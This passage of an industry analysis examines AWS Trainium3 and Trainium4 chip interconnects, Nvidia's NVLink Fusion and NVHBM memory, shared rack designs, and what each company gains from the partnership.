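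1. Each chip works out which eight experts each of its 100 tokens needs and sends them copies of the token's numbers. That makes 800 copies, or 12.8 MB.
2. The chips run their experts on the tokens that arrive.
3. They send the results back, which is another 12.8 MB per chip on average.
4. Each chip combines the results for its own tokens and starts the next layer.

After 60 layers, each chip has sent about 1.5 GB. *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* (Patel, Nishball and Chu, 2025) reports that Trainium3's links carry 1.2 TB a second in each direction, so the transfers take about 1.3 milliseconds. Each exchange also has a fixed delay, which Amazon puts at just under 10 microseconds, so the 120 exchanges add about 1.2 milliseconds. A user who receives 140 tokens a second gets one every 7.1 milliseconds, so communication takes about a third of the time per token.

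The network between systems gives most Trainium3 chips 200 gigabits (25 gigabytes) a second, about one forty-eighth of the speed of the links inside a system. The same transfers would take 61 milliseconds over this network, so users would get at most 16 tokens a second however fast the chips were.

AWS connects systems through the Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA), which can join thousands of UltraServers with up to 1 million Trainium chips in total. EFA suits work that the operator can divide into larger pieces. In training, for example, separate groups of machines can each hold a copy of the model and process different examples, then combine their adjustments once per cycle instead of exchanging results twice per layer.

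Nvidia's systems have the same two levels. According to SemiAnalysis, the older H100 GPU gets 450 GB a second over NVLink, Nvidia's link within a system, and 50 GB a second over the network between systems. Amazon wrote in August that its GPU and Trainium machines all use EFA, including those with NVLink Fusion. NVLink would therefore replace NeuronLink, Amazon's link within a Trainium system, but not EFA.

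### What NVLink Fusion supplies

Amazon has already redesigned NeuronLink once. Trainium2 chips form a grid in which each chip connects only to its neighbors, so messages to distant chips have to pass through others. This is a problem for mixture-of-experts models, in which a token may need an expert on any chip. Trainium3 added switches that let each chip send messages to any other without passing through the chips between them.

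Patel and colleagues report that AWS planned to use three kinds of switch during Trainium3's life. The first two use PCIe, the standard connection inside servers, and the last uses UALink, an open standard for linking accelerators. With this plan, Amazon could introduce Trainium3 with available parts and improve the network later.

NVLink Fusion lets a chipmaker buy much of this equipment from Nvidia and its suppliers. The main part is a chiplet, a small piece of silicon that connects the chipmaker's processor to NVLink. Nvidia also offers the switches, its standard MGX rack design, and a link between accelerators and CPUs. According to Nvidia, other suppliers make the chassis, power equipment and cooling.

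A company that uses NVLink Fusion still designs its own processor, so Annapurna would keep Trainium's tensor engines, scratchpads and the instructions that control them. The parts Nvidia lists for NVLink Fusion don't include CUDA support for the other company's chip, so customers would still have to port CUDA code to Trainium.

In December 2025, Amazon wrote that Trainium4 was "being designed to support" NVLink Fusion. It expected Trainium4, Graviton and EFA to work together in common MGX racks that could hold either GPU or Trainium servers. Nvidia called Trainium4 the first product of a collaboration that would last several generations. NAND Research's *AWS Trainium3* identifies the planned connection as NVLink 6.

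### How NVHBM differs from standard memory

Each stack of HBM sits on a base die, which connects the memory to the accelerator. In the standard design, the memory controller, the circuitry that schedules reads and writes, is on the accelerator. An industry standard defines the connection between the base die and the accelerator so that one company's memory works with another's processor. This requires a very wide connection, with more than 2,000 signal pins for HBM4, the current generation, according to Counterpoint Research's *The $Trillion Bottleneck* (2026).

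NVHBM moves the memory controller into the base die. The connection to the accelerator can then be narrower and faster, because it no longer has to follow the memory standard. The accelerator's designer can use the space this frees on the accelerator for more arithmetic units or a larger scratchpad. Nvidia designs the base die, and memory companies manufacture it.

NVIDIA claims its technology offers up to 30 percent more bandwidth, 15 percent lower memory power and up to 25 percent more area for computing than HBM4E, the next version of standard memory. The extra bandwidth would help most when a chip is generating answers.

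The power saving is small. In a technical post, NVIDIA estimates that a one-gigawatt data center could fit 15,000 more accelerators if each drew 2,000 watts. It would hold about 500,000 without the saving, so the gain is 3 percent. Memory accounts for only about a fifth of each accelerator's power in this example.

Nobody outside Nvidia can check most of the claims yet. HBM4E is still at the sample stage and should launch in 2027, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia unveils custom high-bandwidth memory promising higher bandwidth and lower power use*. Counterpoint Research says Nvidia has not disclosed the baseline for its comparisons. It considers only one figure checkable, a 67 percent reduction in the area of the interface circuitry, which follows from the smaller number of pins.

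Marvell, which helped design Trainium2, described a memory similar to Nvidia's in December 2024. Marvell's *Custom HBM Compute Architecture* also claims up to 25 percent more area for computing and a third more memory capacity. Amazon therefore has at least one possible alternative, though Counterpoint Research notes that Marvell had no named customer for it.

Amazon's August announcement commits it to very little beyond joint work. Annapurna "will now work with" NVHBM, which "would give Trainium access to" faster and more efficient memory in partnership with memory suppliers. Amazon specified no chip, quantity or date. Nafea Bshara, an Annapurna vice president, likewise spoke only of "future AWS infrastructure designs."

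### What Trainium4 will use

In December 2026, AWS described a faster version of its own link, NeuronLink, for Trainium4. It will have twice the bandwidth of the Trainium3 version and connect up to 1,152 chips, according to 智东西's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026), a Chinese technology site's account of the conference. Le Fil IA also reports the doubled bandwidth. Neither account mentions NVLink, nor does the part of Garman's speech that Haranas reproduced.

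AWS has not necessarily dropped NVLink, since Nvidia said in August that Annapurna would support NVLink Fusion "starting with Trainium4." The most likely explanation is that Trainium4 will come in two versions, one using UALink and the other NVLink, as Patel and colleagues predicted a year earlier. They expected the NVLink version to take longer because its extra chiplet needs more testing and most of the relevant Nvidia engineers would be busy with Rubin.

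The first Trainium4 UltraServers, due in the second half of 2027, will therefore probably use NeuronLink, with an NVLink version later. AWS has not confirmed this or said whether the new NeuronLink uses UALink underneath. In August, Amazon mentioned machines "using NVLink Fusion" under a heading about what customers could use today, but no Trainium chip then on sale supported it.

Sources disagree about whether Trainium4 will have NVHBM. Counterpoint Research writes that Annapurna will start using it with Trainium4, while TechRadar says Amazon has not specified a chip. TechRadar is closer to Nvidia's announcement, which ties Trainium4 to NVLink Fusion but names no chip for NVHBM. StorageReview's *NVIDIA NVHBM Moves the Memory Controller Into the HBM Stack* makes the same distinction in its text, although its web address and headline coverage put Trainium4 "first in line".

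The schedule also makes NVHBM unlikely in the first Trainium4 chips. Annapurna would have to redesign the processor to move the memory controller off it, and the companies announced their work on NVHBM only about a year before Trainium4 is due. By December, Garman was already describing the performance AWS was seeing from Trainium4.

Trainium4's higher memory bandwidth doesn't require NVHBM either. Patel and colleagues expected it to have eight stacks of HBM4, compared with four stacks of the older HBM3E in Trainium3. Each HBM4 stack has twice as many data pins, so Trainium4 would have four times the bandwidth even if each pin ran at Trainium3's 9.6 gigabits a second. AWS's newer target of five times the bandwidth would need about 12 gigabits a second per pin, which faster standard memory could provide.

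### What Amazon gains from a shared rack

Amazon could use a common rack design to postpone its choice between GPUs and Trainium. AWS starts work on a data center long before it installs servers, and the building's cooling and power equipment have to suit the racks. Patel and colleagues expected most Trainium3 chips delivered in 2026 to go into air-cooled racks, but Nvidia's largest Blackwell systems use liquid cooling. A hall equipped only for air-cooled racks can't simply take those GPUs.

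If both chips used MGX racks with the same power and cooling, AWS could finish a data center first and fill it with whichever chip was available or in demand. Nvidia advertises this as "flexible reprovisioning of data center capacity." This flexibility would help AWS most during a shortage, when a late delivery of one chip might otherwise leave a hall empty. It would also make it easier for AWS to replace a planned GPU order with Trainium, which is a risk for Nvidia.

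The shared rack design gives AWS only limited flexibility. To switch a running rack from one kind of chip to the other, AWS would have to remove expensive servers and find another use for them. Customers' software written for the old chips would not automatically run on the new ones. AWS may also fill each rack with only one kind of chip, rather than combining GPUs and Trainium.

AWS can already combine different chips without NVLink. Its Trainium3SR system hands each request from one kind of chip to the other over EFA. This needs much less communication than splitting every layer between the chips, because the handover happens only once per request. GPUs and Trainium could in principle divide inference the same way.

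Adopting Nvidia's rack could make Amazon's systems harder to service. Patel and colleagues report that some Trainium3 racks have a spare switch tray, so technicians can replace a tray while the system runs. With the Nvidia racks they compared, operators have to stop all the work in the rack first. This matters more to AWS, which has to keep the machines running, than to a company that only sells them.

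A standard rack could also help Amazon sell Trainium outside AWS. Other companies' data centers may already have space for MGX racks, and their staff may know how to maintain them. But Nvidia would then supply parts for a product that competes with its GPUs. Neither company has said whether the license lets Amazon sell NVLink systems to others.

### What Nvidia gains from helping a competitor

Counterpoint Research sees NVHBM mainly as a way for Nvidia to sell everything for a custom accelerator except the processor. Five days after the August announcement, the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek adopted NVLink Fusion and agreed to offer it to its customers, in a deal that included $3.5 billion from Nvidia. Nvidia evidently wants a share of the whole custom-chip market, not only of Amazon's program.

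Nvidia's revenue from Trainium would still be small compared with its GPU sales. Assuming Nvidia received $3,000 per Trainium chip for its connections and switches, a million chips would bring in $3 billion. A million GPUs would bring in $30 billion to $50 billion at the prices assumed earlier. If each Trainium chip replaced one GPU, Nvidia would recover only 6 to 10 percent of the lost GPU revenue. NVHBM and rack parts could raise that share, but Nvidia would still much rather sell the GPU.

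The companies have not published the license fees. Patel and colleagues believe AWS obtained favorable terms that are unlikely to give Nvidia its usual gross margin of about 75 percent. They argue that Nvidia has a strategic reason to charge less, because NVLink in Trainium would keep AWS tied to Nvidia's systems.

Nvidia's influence depends on which parts Amazon adopts. The table compares Trainium3 with a future Trainium system that uses everything Nvidia offers.

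| Part | Trainium3 | With NVLink Fusion and NVHBM |
|---|---|---|
| Processor design | Annapurna and its design partners | Annapurna and its design partners |
| Links within a system | NeuronLink | NVLink |
| Memory controller | on the Trainium processor | Nvidia's design, in the memory stack |
| Memory manufacturer | SK Hynix and Micron | memory companies, using Nvidia's base die |
| Rack | Amazon's design | Nvidia's MGX design |
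| Network between systems | EFA | EFA |

Amazon already depends on other companies for important parts of Trainium. Synopsys licenses the circuits for Trainium3's PCIe links to Amazon, and the Taiwanese firm Alchip handles the chip's physical design. Buying parts from Nvidia would extend this practice, but Nvidia, unlike Synopsys and Alchip, sells a competing accelerator and could put its own products first when engineers or components are scarce. The expected delay to the NVLink version of Trainium4 is an early example.

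Amazon can limit the risk from NVLink by keeping NeuronLink in production, as it appears to be doing. NVHBM would be harder to abandon. A processor without a memory controller can't use standard HBM, so Annapurna would have to design another version to switch back. TechRadar also reports that NVHBM is available only through NVLink Fusion, so Amazon's use of the memory would depend on its NVLink agreement. If Amazon made a Trainium generation only with NVHBM, it would need Nvidia's cooperation to build every chip in that generation, including those meant to replace Nvidia's GPUs.
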